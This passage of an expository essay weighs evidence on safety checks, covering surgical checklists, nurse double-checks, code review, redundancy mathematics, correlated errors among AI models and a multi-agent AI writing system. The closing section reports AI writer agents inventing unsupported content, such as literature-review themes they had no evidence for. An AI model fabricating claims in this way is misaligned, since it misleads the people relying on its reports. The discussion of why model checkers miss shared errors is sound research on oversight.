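The leaders of the two studies took opposite sides in a 2019 BMJ debate, *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande objected that the Ontario researchers had looked too soon after adoption and had included many low-risk outpatient procedures. They pointed to Scotland, where deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 39% during a carefully supported national programme, with no such change among patients who did not have surgery. David Urbach and Justin Dimick argued that the large effects in favourable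 studies tend to come from selected hospitals or patients. In South Carolina, for example, deaths fell by 22% at hospitals that completed a checklist programme, but there was no overall effect across the state. Hospitals that can complete a demanding programme may have been improving anyway.

Selection can also mislead within a single hospital. In one Dutch study, patients whose teams completed the whole checklist had less than half the odds of dying. But teams are more likely to skip items when they are trying to save a patient who is bleeding heavily, which would put the sickest patients in the incomplete group.

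A 2016 review of 25 studies, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, found that only four had a control group from the same period. Of the 18 that measured deaths, four found a significant fall and one a significant rise. No study in a developed country found a significant fall, whereas three-quarters of those in developing countries did. We would expect this pattern if checklists help most where staff often omit important steps. A modest benefit is more plausible than a halving of deaths in a well-equipped hospital.

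### Catheter infections in Michigan and England

Intensive-care patients often have a catheter in a large vein, through which bacteria can enter the blood. A programme in Michigan promoted five practices to prevent this, including washing hands, cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine and removing catheters that patients no longer needed. *An intervention to decrease catheter-related bloodstream infections in the ICU* (Pronovost and colleagues, 2006) reports the results from 103 intensive care units. Within 18 months the mean infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days. The median fell from 2.7 to zero, so at least half of the units reported no infections.

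The Michigan study had no control group either, but *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) cites a later randomised trial elsewhere in which hospitals using the programme improved faster than the general trend. The paper itself examines Matching Michigan, England's attempt to repeat the programme. More than 200 units joined between 2009 and 2011, and the infection rate in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days, an apparent 60% reduction.

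However, the units joined in four stages, and infection rates were falling just as fast in the units still waiting to join. Rates of infections caught outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, were also falling. Spain started a programme in 192 units in the same year as England, and *Trends in the epidemiology of catheter-related bloodstream infections* credits it with halving the risk in 18 months. Given the English result, some or all of that fall might have happened without the programme.

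None of this counts against hand-washing or chlorhexidine. Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing staff in 19 English units and found the recommended practices in wide use in all of them, including two that had not joined the programme. The Department of Health had promoted these practices for years. Yet only two of the 17 participating units consistently used a checklist while inserting catheters. Most staff seem to have learned the practices through some mixture of training, ready-made equipment packs and official pressure. This supports the second premise in its broad form, that organisations make people more dependable, but suggests that the checklist itself contributed little.

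A randomised trial in Brazil is the strongest evidence against expecting too much from checklists. In *Effect of a quality improvement intervention with daily round checklists, goal setting* (2016), researchers assigned 59 intensive care units to use daily checklists, set goals for each patient and prompt doctors about missed care, while another 59 continued as usual. In the checklist units 32.9% of patients died, compared with 34.8% in the others, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the severity of patients' illnesses and each unit's earlier record. Some care improved. For example, doctors avoided heavy sedation more often, and staff rated their teamwork more highly. Many intensive-care patients die of their illness despite good care, so a check can reduce omissions without measurably reducing deaths.

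### Double-checking medicines and software

Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk medicines before giving them. Koyama and colleagues found 13 studies of double checking for their review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019). They judged three to be of high quality, and only one of those showed fewer errors.

*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports a direct test of double-checking, in which observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to children in hospital. Most nurses did the required double-checks, but rarely independently. In what the researchers call a "primed" check, the first nurse tells the second the answer before the second has worked it out. Errors were no fewer and no less serious with primed checks than with a check by one nurse.

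When nurses did a second check that the rules did not require, errors were less common and less serious. Perhaps a check works better when a nurse asks for it because something seems wrong. Careful nurses may also be more likely to ask for one.

A double-check takes 6.4 minutes on average, according to Westbrook and colleagues, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. An older study, which *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes as a classic, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two checkers and 2.98 with one. If both sets of figures applied to the same ward, it would spend up to 124 hours on double-checks for each error prevented. That could be worthwhile for a chemotherapy drug that can kill at the wrong dose, but hardly for a mild painkiller.

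The Institute for Safe Medication Practices similarly argues, in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously*, that a shortage of good studies is no reason to abandon double-checks, provided hospitals choose carefully where to use them. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of Italian units, offers some support. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs were better at detecting errors than units that checked every drug, though the two groups may also differ in other ways.

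Software teams also rely on second readers. In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM described formal inspections, in which members of a small group prepare separately and then go through the code together. In one project, inspections found 82% of the errors that eventually came to light. Most firms now use a lighter process, in which a colleague reads a proposed change on screen and leaves comments. When Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird studied this practice at Microsoft in 2013, developers and managers said its main purpose was to find defects, but only 14% of the sampled comments were about defects. A larger share were about making the code clearer or tidier.

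The 14% leaves out the defects that reviewers missed, so it is not a catch rate. Shane McIntosh and colleagues came closer to measuring the benefit of review in 2014, using records from three large open-source projects. They estimated that parts of the software whose changes received little discussion from reviewers had up to five more defects after release. The study was observational, so those parts may have had more defects for other reasons. Still, like the nursing study, it suggests that how much effort reviewers put in matters more than whether a review formally took place.

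### Why a procedure works in one hospital and not in another

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after public reporting began. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, doubted such figures in an editorial, which The Hospitalist covered in *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. The province had not required formal team training, and a hospital could report a checklist as complete even if a nurse had ticked the boxes while everyone else kept working.

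A ticked checklist can hide unsafe practice. In England, a junior doctor told Dixon-Woods and colleagues about inserting catheters with only gloves for protection, because the senior doctor in charge did it that way and would not allow any other. Even if everyone in the room had known the checklist by heart, it would have made no difference unless someone had the standing to stop the procedure.

The researchers judged that the programme had transformed one of the 17 participating units, helped five build on earlier efforts and changed little in the other 11. The transformed unit had discovered that its infection rate was far higher than staff had believed. A young senior doctor then arranged for an experienced nurse to watch insertions and interrupt any breach of sterile technique. The nurse could interrupt senior doctors too, who made a point of letting juniors see this, and the unit's infections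 fell to zero.

Among the 11 units that changed little, some dismissed high infection rates as bad data. Others took low rates as proof that they had nothing to fix, although the data were not always good enough to show this. Many had already worked for years to prevent infections and saw the programme as one more government demand. That view was reasonable, since most of the recommended practices were already official policy.

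Even a willing checker may find it hard to stay alert. At the older study's rate of about three errors per 1,000 medicines, a nurse who makes ten checks a day will come across an error roughly once a month. After weeks of finding nothing, checking can easily seem pointless. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (2026), a review of the research, lists low perceived risk among the reasons nurses skip checks, along with interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse. In *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025), a simulation exercise with planted errors, hospital staff performed a median of one of the seven steps in a double-check.

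Some barriers to error depend less on human attention. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses to Reduce Medication Administration Errors* (2025), another review, cites two Australian studies in which electronic medication systems modestly but significantly reduced errors. Software can require a nurse to enter a missing dose every time, however many doses the nurse has already given that day. But it also makes new mistakes possible, such as choosing the wrong line from a menu.

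### Do more safeguards make a system safer?

The best-known account of layered safeguards is the Swiss cheese model of James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. Reason pictured each safeguard as a slice of cheese with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices briefly line up. Some holes come from active failures, such as a nurse picking up the wrong syringe. Others come from latent conditions, such as understaffing or two drugs in near-identical packaging, which may exist for years before they contribute to an accident. The model encourages managers to look beyond the last person who made a mistake.

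The Swiss cheese model can also encourage people to keep adding layers of checking. In an invented example, one nurse working alone catches 90% of wrong doses. A second nurse who catches 90% of the remainder would bring the total to 99%. But suppose the first nurse relaxes because a colleague will check, and catches only 70%, while the second trusts the first and catches only half of the rest. Together they would catch 85%, fewer than the first nurse caught alone. The survey of oncology nurses cites warnings in earlier research that double-checking diffuses responsibility in this way.

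Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, made a more general case against piling up safeguards in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble spreads faster than people can work out what is happening. An extra safety device adds parts and interactions, so it can cause the accident it was meant to prevent. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that the designers had added late as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

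Perrow's theory is hard to test because there is no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling, and an analyst who already knows that a system failed can easily conclude that it was too complex. Perrow also accepted that many famous disasters, including the chemical leak at Bhopal, had more ordinary causes such as bad management.

Around the same time, researchers at Berkeley were studying organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow. Aircraft carriers, air traffic control and some nuclear plants were complex and tightly coupled, yet had few serious accidents. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described the habits these high reliability organisations share. According to a summary for doctors in The Hospitalist, their staff discuss near misses openly and without blame, distrust simple explanations and pay close attention to how the work is really going. In one story from this research,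 a sailor on a carrier reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Commanders diverted the aircraft already in the air until the crew found the tool. The next day they publicly praised the sailor who had lost it.

The Berkeley group's research has a selection problem, because the group chose organisations for their good records and did not check whether others with the same habits had bad ones. Aircraft carriers have money, constant training and a clear chain of command, which many hospitals and offices lack.

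Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, sees safety as a control problem. Someone has to keep the system within certain limits, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. To do this, they need the authority to act, accurate feedback and a correct picture of the system's current state. If those in control receive poor feedback or give conflicting orders, an accident can happen without any component breaking. Leveson rejects the idea that an accident is a chain of failures that one more barrier could break.

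In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing all 71 people on board. An air traffic controller had told one crew to descend, while the automatic collision-avoidance system in their cockpit instructed them to climb. They obeyed the controller. The other crew also descended, following the instruction from their own collision-avoidance system. In the Swiss cheese model, the controller and the automatic system are two layers of protection. Leveson's method would lead an analyst to ask in advance which one a pilot should obey when their instructions conflict.

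The hospital evidence fits Leveson's account better than a simple count of barriers. The English unit that was transformed had a nurse with the authority to interrupt and infection data that staff believed, which gave them feedback. Many of the other units had the same recommended practices but lacked one or both of these. This also fits Reason's model, as a slice with very large holes, but that model is less useful for working out how to make the holes smaller.

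### How much depends on the worker

The alternative to the second premise is that people are dependable mostly because of their own training, skill and ability to correct mistakes. There is good evidence that skill matters. In 2013 John Birkmeyer and colleagues asked 20 weight-loss surgeons in Michigan for a video of a typical operation and had other surgeons rate it without knowing who was operating. Among patients of the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons, 14.5% had complications, compared with 5.2% for the highest-rated quarter. All 20 were qualified and took part in the same statewide quality programme, yet this gap was wider than the fall in complications that Haynes and colleagues found after introducing the checklist.

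The ability to recover after something goes wrong also matters. In 2009 Amir Ghaferi and colleagues compared American hospitals with high and low death rates after surgery. The two groups had similar rates of major complications, about 18% and 16%, but 21.4% of patients with a major complication died in the high-mortality hospitals, compared with 12.5% in the low-mortality ones. Saving these patients takes a nurse who notices early that a patient looks unwell, but also enough nurses on the ward and a senior doctor who comes when called.

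Part of what looks like personal skill apparently comes from knowing a particular team, its equipment and its routines. Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano studied heart surgeons who operated at more than one hospital, and reported in 2006 that a surgeon's results at a hospital improved with the number of operations the surgeon had recently done there, but not with the number done elsewhere.

Procedures also depend on workers to fill their gaps. Employees who want to pressure an employer without striking sometimes "work to rule", doing exactly what the written procedures require and nothing more. The tactic works because the rules alone are not enough to keep the organisation running smoothly.

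It is hard to say whether reliability comes mainly from the worker or from the review, because their effects multiply and there is no single correct way to divide the credit. Suppose a clerk makes 1,000 errors in a year and corrects 90% of them unprompted, and a reviewer catches 80% of the remaining 100. Twenty errors get through. Without the reviewer, 100 would get through, and without the clerk's own corrections, 200 would. The clerk removes 900 errors and the reviewer only 80, but the reviewer still cuts the number that get through to a fifth.

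The studies do support a weaker premise, that organisational safeguards make human work substantially more dependable when people actually use them. They cannot show how large the total effect is, because each measures the effect of adding one check to many existing ones. For the same reason, a disappointing result for an extra checklist does not mean that the older safeguards do little.

The weaker premise is less reassuring than the original for an employer thinking of replacing the clerk. A new worker who made the same slips but corrected only half of them would leave the reviewer five times as many errors to find.

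## When several fallible checkers are better than one

The third premise is that the features that make organisational scaffolding work do not require human workers. The strongest support for this comes from mathematics that engineers developed for machines. It shows that several unreliable checkers, human or machine, can together be very reliable, provided they don't all make the same mistakes.

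### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Computers in the early 1950s contained thousands of vacuum tubes, any of which could fail. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), the mathematician John von Neumann proved that a machine could compute dependably even if each of its parts occasionally gave a wrong signal. The basic method was to give the same task to three identical machines and accept the answer that at least two of them gave.

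Suppose the task is a yes-or-no question and each machine is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two machines err, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three err, which has probability p³:

probability that the majority is wrong = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If three machines err independently, each 10% of the time, their majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Voting helps only when the machines are right more often than not. If each errs 60% of the time, the majority vote is wrong about 65% of the time.

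The component that counts the votes can fail too. If it reverses the result with probability ε, the final answer is wrong with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³). A counter that fails 1% of the time raises the error rate from 2.8% to about 3.7%, and even with three perfect machines the error rate would be 1%. Von Neumann showed that in a long chain of such votes, the error rate settles below 50% only if each counter fails less than one time in six. Otherwise it drifts towards 50%, which is no better than chance.

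If the designer tripled the machinery again at every step, a calculation 160 steps long would need more parts than the estimated number of electrons in the universe. A design that needed fewer parts carried each signal on a bundle of parallel lines and used frequent votes to correct the lines that had gone wrong. Even then, with parts that fail 0.5% of the time, a computer with 2,500 tubes would need about 14,000 lines in each bundle to average eight hours between errors.

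The design that uses fewer parts works only if errors are scattered at random across the bundle of lines. Von Neumann therefore added a component between stages to shuffle the lines. Without it, copies of a single error could enter the same vote and outnumber the correct signal. The proof also assumes that each part has a fixed chance of failing, whatever its inputs and history, an assumption von Neumann called unrealistic.

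### Checks in sequence and failures in common

Offices more often arrange checks one after another. If a worker has an error rate e and each check has a catch rate c, each check lets through a share 1 − c of the errors that reach it. After k checks, the remaining error rate is:

e(1 − c)ᵏ

If 5% of entries contain an error and each of three checks catches 70% of the errors that reach it, an average of 0.135% of entries will still be wrong at the end. In 1,000 entries, the 50 original errors fall to an average of 15 after one check, 4.5 after two and 1.35 after three.

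The formula assumes that each check catches the same share of the errors that reach it. In practice, the early checks tend to remove the easy errors. Suppose 40 of the 50 errors are obvious and each check catches 85% of them, while the other ten are subtle and each check catches only 10%. A single check still catches 70% of the 50. But after three checks about 7.4 errors remain, more than five times as many as the formula predicts, and nearly all of them are subtle.

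Voters can also fail together. Suppose each voter's total error rate is still 10%, but on 2% of tasks something, such as an ambiguous instruction, misleads all of them. On the other 98% of tasks, each voter then errs independently about 8.2% of the time, since 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082 is about 0.10. The error rate of a majority of three is 0.02 + 0.98 × (3 × 0.082² − 2 × 0.082³), or about 3.9%.

| Number of voters | Majority's error rate if all errors are independent | Majority's error rate if all voters fail together on 2% of tasks |
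|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 2.5% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 2.03% |

Adding more voters cannot bring the error rate in the last column below 2%. An employer who tested the voters one at a time would find that each errs 10% of the time in both cases, and would not learn that nine of them voting together could be wrong over 20 times as often as expected.

### False alarms are the price of more checks

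Extra checks also reject more correct work. Suppose three checkers each have a catch rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 10%, and any one of them can send an entry back. Together they catch 97.3% of the errors, but a correct entry passes all three only 72.9% of the time (0.9³). In the accountant's 1,000 entries, they would find about 49 of the 50 errors but also send back about 257 of the 950 correct entries.

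The firm could instead require two of the three checkers to object. The group's false alarm rate would fall to 2.8%, or about 27 correct entries, but its catch rate would also fall, to 78.4%, leaving 11 errors in the books. A hospital pharmacy might accept hundreds of unnecessary queries to stop ten more wrong doses, but a firm sorting old emails probably would not accept that many to catch ten more misfiled ones. These figures also assume that the checkers make mistakes independently. If all three object to the same correct entries, a majority rule does little to reduce false alarms.

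### Programs that fail on the same input

Spare parts protect against wear because two pumps rarely wear out at the same moment. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that we cannot simply assume the same of software design mistakes. Identical copies of a program contain identical mistakes. In N-version programming, several programmers therefore separately write their own versions of a program, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority output.

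In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another and accepted each version only after it passed 200 tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of another version that had already been through several million tests.

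The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed. About half of the faults the researchers found involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Programmers at the two universities made some of the same mistakes without any contact.

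Redundancy still helped a great deal. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that a program picked at random fails on about 700 inputs in a million, while at least two of three programs picked at random fail on about 37. A majority vote among three would therefore cut failures about 19-fold. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one input in a million, a reduction of more than 600-fold. An engineer who assumed independence would be right to add the extra versions but would greatly overestimate how safe they made the system.

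The programs were short, at up to about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and the researchers accused some of them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. But the critics could not easily prove that programs fail independently either. Ricky Butler and George Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish this at the failure rates that life-critical systems require. For example, showing that two programs fail together less than once in a billion runs would take billions of runs.

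Cost also discouraged engineers from using the method, because three versions cost about three times as much as one. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people have started experimenting with multiple versions again because AI models have made programs much cheaper to write.

### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, an impressive demonstration of voting with AI models. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, so a model that gets one move in 1,000 wrong would make about 1,000 mistakes.

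MAKER gives every move to a fresh copy of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. Each copy receives the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and has to return the next move and the new position. The system keeps asking for answers until one of them has three more votes than any other. If a single answer is wrong with probability e, and all the wrong answers are the same, the chance that the wrong answer gets k votes ahead first is:

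eᵏ ÷ (eᵏ + (1 − e)ᵏ)

When e is one in 1,000 and k is 3, this is about one in a billion per move, so the whole run has about a 0.1% chance of an error. If e were 1%, the same rule would lead to about one error in the run on average, and raising k to 4 would reduce the chance of any error to about 1%. The lead needed to keep the risk of an error low grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per step. MAKER completed all the moves correctly.

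The system also discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format, even if the move might be right. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that such answers often came from a model whose reasoning had gone wrong. Discarding a correct answer only means making one more call to a cheap model.

Even on this simple task, the errors were not fully independent. One move took 18 rounds of voting, and the first two answers were both wrong on more moves than expected by chance. Discarding suspect answers removed some of these shared errors.

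Few jobs are this easy to divide. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model didn't have to plan. A short description gave each copy everything relevant to its move. Correct answers were always identical, so a computer could count votes by exact match. That wouldn't work for legal memos, because two good ones might share hardly a sentence. The researchers also knew the correct moves in advance, so they could measure the error rate and choose k before the main run. A conventional program could have solved the puzzle too, but the purpose was to test the voting.

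All of MAKER's votes came from one model. Repeated votes can remove its random errors, but if the model's most likely answer to a question is wrong, more votes only make that answer more certain to win. The obvious next step in correcting that kind of error is to ask a different model.

### How many votes is a panel of models worth?

Statisticians can express how far a group's errors overlap as an effective number of votes. For each pair of voters, they calculate φ, the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two always err together. For k voters with an average correlation of φ:

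effective number of votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven model families. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.18 independent votes. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6.

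The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. The best member beat the panel on two similar sets of questions. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, but would have been wrong only about 0.02% of the time if the models had erred independently. A manager who reviewed only the cases on which the models disagreed would miss all of these errors. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

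Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the answer key was decided by popular vote. But the result was similar on a test with firmer answers, where the nine models chose the better of two responses and were worth 1.99 votes. All of these tasks are simple classifications, so they don't show how far models share errors when reviewing code or a long report. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also old.

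Newer models do not seem to be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. That study is old, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same tendency among models released in 2026.

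Hossain and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. The models came from different developers, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. This made the three equivalent to only 1.41 independent votes. Five small open-weight models were right only 66% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.20. The researchers did not identify why the strong models' errors were more correlated. These models may fail mainly on the same hard questions, but the correlation barely changed when the researchers adjusted for how difficult the small models found each question.

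### What a second model can catch

A high correlation does not by itself make a pair of models worse. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two checkers with error rates p₁ and p₂ are both wrong:

p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Two models that each err 8% of the time, with a correlation of 0.56 between their errors, are both wrong on 4.8% of questions. If each model errs 34% of the time and the correlation is only 0.20, both are wrong on 16%. The more accurate models share a larger proportion of their errors, but they are both wrong less often because each makes far fewer errors.

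The same formula gives a rough catch rate for one model checking another. Suppose both answer a question with two options, and the checker objects whenever its answer differs from the worker's. The worker is wrong 8% of the time, like the strong models that Hossain and colleagues tested. The last row below uses the average correlation of 0.07 they found between strong and small models.

| Checker | Share of the worker's errors it catches | Share of correct work it rejects |
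|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate, independent errors | 92% | 8% |
| Equally accurate, correlation 0.56 | 40% | 3.5% |
| Small model, errs 34% of the time, correlation 0.07 | 55% | 33% |

The equally accurate checker misses most of the worker's errors because it makes them too. The small model catches more of them but rejects a third of the correct work. Kim and colleagues observed both problems when they used one model's answers to grade others. The grader accepted wrong answers that matched its own, so it overrated models weaker than itself. It also rejected correct answers to questions it had gotten wrong, so it underrated stronger models.

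Buying models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers based on each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The two models' accuracy mattered more than whether they belonged to the same family.

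Mixing strong and weak models brings a similar trade-off. When Hossain and colleagues combined six strong models with the five small ones, the effective number of votes rose from 1.88 to 3.83. On one test, the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 achieved by themselves. On a second, harder test, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against their 68.0%. The effective number of votes measures how much independent evidence a panel provides, so an employer cannot use it to tell which panel will be most accurate.

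### When every model is wrong

An employer also cannot work out how often the whole panel fails from the correlations between pairs of models. Suppose three models each fail 50 of 100 tasks. Model A fails tasks 1 to 50, and Model B fails tasks 1 to 25 and 51 to 75. If Model C fails tasks 1 to 25 and 76 to 100, all three fail together on 25 tasks. If Model C instead fails tasks 26 to 75, the three never all fail the same task. In both cases every pair shares 25 failures, so every correlation is the same.

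*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured the share of questions that every model in a pool gets wrong. A vote can only select an answer that some model has given, so its accuracy cannot exceed 100% minus this share. The same limit applies to a router, which sends each question to the model that seems best suited to it. Chen's pool had 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which have since been superseded. All 67 failed on 5.2% of a set of competition maths problems, more than twice the rate that the correlations between pairs of models would suggest. This estimate rests on only 17 problems, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Chen also found that whole pools failed on 7.9% of a set of coding tasks and 12.7% of a set of science questions with free-form answers.

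A majority vote can miss the right answer even when some model has it. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote was right for only 84.3%. The best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

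That comparison is somewhat unfair to voting, because the panel gave equal votes to several weak or old models, including Command R from August 2024. The 15 models averaged about 74.6%, so the vote was still much better than a model picked at random. A law firm that couldn't tell which model was best would gain from a vote, but one with a few hundred questions answered by its own lawyers could identify the best model and would probably do better using it alone.

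### People share errors too

Human checkers do not err independently either. Knight and Leveson's programmers did not, and neither did the nurses who told a colleague the answer before asking for a second check. If organisations have become dependable despite shared human errors, shared errors among AI models do not refute the third premise, although they do reduce how much each extra checker contributes.

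The gap between people and models may be large, however. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people, answering the same questions as the models, were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, about twice as many as the nine models. The estimate is rough because Kohli drew ten answers to each question from the pool of 100 instead of following individual people across questions. The method also favours people, because the answer key was the majority opinion of that same pool. A fairer comparison would need an independent answer key and records of which person gave which answer.

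Checkers' independence also depends on which people a firm chooses. Ten accountants from the same training course may share a misconception about a tax rule that a tax lawyer might notice immediately. Firms can look for people with different training and experience, but they have less choice among AI models, since the strongest come from a few companies and, on the evidence so far, tend to fail on the same questions.

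### Checks of a different kind

Checks that do not rely on another model's judgement are more promising. An automated test runs a program and compares the output with the required one. A proof checker confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from the rules of logic. Software can look up whether a cited statute exists. These checks are unlikely to accept a wrong answer because it is plausible, as another model might. A test can also reject every answer when all the models are wrong, whereas a vote has to choose one.

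More voters would clearly not help with some of the Colombian questions, but a source might. Some were about a document missing from the prompt, and one was about a court ruling too recent to be in the models' training data. Manrique and colleagues therefore recommend grounding answers in authoritative sources, although they did not test how much this would help.

Software can sometimes find an error without having the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. A model that answers yes to both must be wrong about one. If two models both do this, the check exposes an error that comparing their answers would miss. But a model that answers both questions as if 61 were larger would pass, so the check can find fewer of models' errors as their answers become more consistent.

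Tests can also miss faults. All of the faults that Knight and Leveson describe had survived 200 tests. They suggest that shared faults may be especially likely to survive, because testing may remove one-off slips more easily than subtle misunderstandings. An AI model that misreads a customer's request may write a program and tests that both reflect the misreading, so the program passes. A proof checker has the same limitation, since it can confirm that a program meets its written specification but not that the specification is what the customer wanted.

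A check is most useful when it brings in information that the worker did not supply. If an agent records a payment of £500 as £5,000, a second agent reading the first one's notes may well accept the figure. Comparing the record with the bank statement will reveal the mistake whichever model made it, because the statement comes from the bank. The comparison will not show whether the firm owed the money. To find that out, someone has to check the invoice against the order and confirm that the goods arrived.

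## AI agents organised to check one another

A firm that wants AI agents to check one another must decide what information each agent gets, which agents can stop the work, and what happens after a rejection. Offices settle these questions with rules and job descriptions, but developers can write some of the answers into software. Two groups that did so published detailed results in early 2026.

### A writer, a fact-checker and a critic

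Waites built a document-writing system with a writer, a fact-checker that sees the sources and a critic that does not. The fact-checker rejects a draft if any claim lacks support. Drafts that pass go to the critic, which scores them out of 100 and returns anything below 85 to the writer with comments. Four more agents handle users, routing, filing and memory.

The critic cannot look at the sources because Waites did not give it the function that lists them. A reviewer who knows that good evidence exists may overlook a draft's failure to present it. The fact-checker needs the sources, so the two checks need separate agents.

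The system completed 327 of the 474 tasks it attempted (69%). Tasks took an average of 4.3 rounds of drafting and checking, and each completed task cost about 29 cents in model fees. The fact-checker classed 381 of 733 drafts (52%) as containing fabrication.

"Fabrication" here covers any draft with even one unsupported claim. The fact-checker once rejected six drafts in a row about the system's own memory. Waites found that some of the features those drafts described did exist, but the source documents did not show this. The rejections were reasonable, since the fact-checker had only those documents to go by. Still, the writer may have invented something in fewer than 52% of drafts.

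Waites treats the nearly even split between acceptances and rejections as a sign that the fact-checker distinguishes good drafts from bad ones, but random decisions would produce the same split. The quality scores are also weak evidence. They rose by an average of 25 points between first and last drafts, but the critic awarded them, and the writer was revising to satisfy the critic. An outside reader might have seen less improvement.

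One assignment was impossible because Waites's system had to summarise the themes of a literature review but was given only a search transcript with titles, authors and snippets. The system invented themes in its first draft, and the fact-checker rejected it. In the second, the system pointed out the mismatch and asked for clarification, but the fact-checker still judged the draft "fabricated", which looks like a false alarm. The third draft only listed the papers, and it passed the fact-check but scored 28. In the fourth, which scored 85, the system openly refused to invent a synthesis and offered four alternatives.

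Neither check would have been enough alone, because the fact-checker accepted the bare list and a critic without the sources might have accepted the invented themes. However, the agents had access to theories of institutional design and may have learned from them that a refusal would be welcome. Waites acknowledges this, but reports a similar progression in an earlier case where the agent had no such material.

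Waites proposes running the same tasks with a single agent, and with a critic that can see the sources but is told to ignore them. Nobody ran either experiment. All the agents used Claude 4.5 models, so the writer and the fact-checker could misread a source in the same way. Waites also acted as a human checker, supervising the work throughout, correcting errors and settling disputes between agents.

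### A team of rivals

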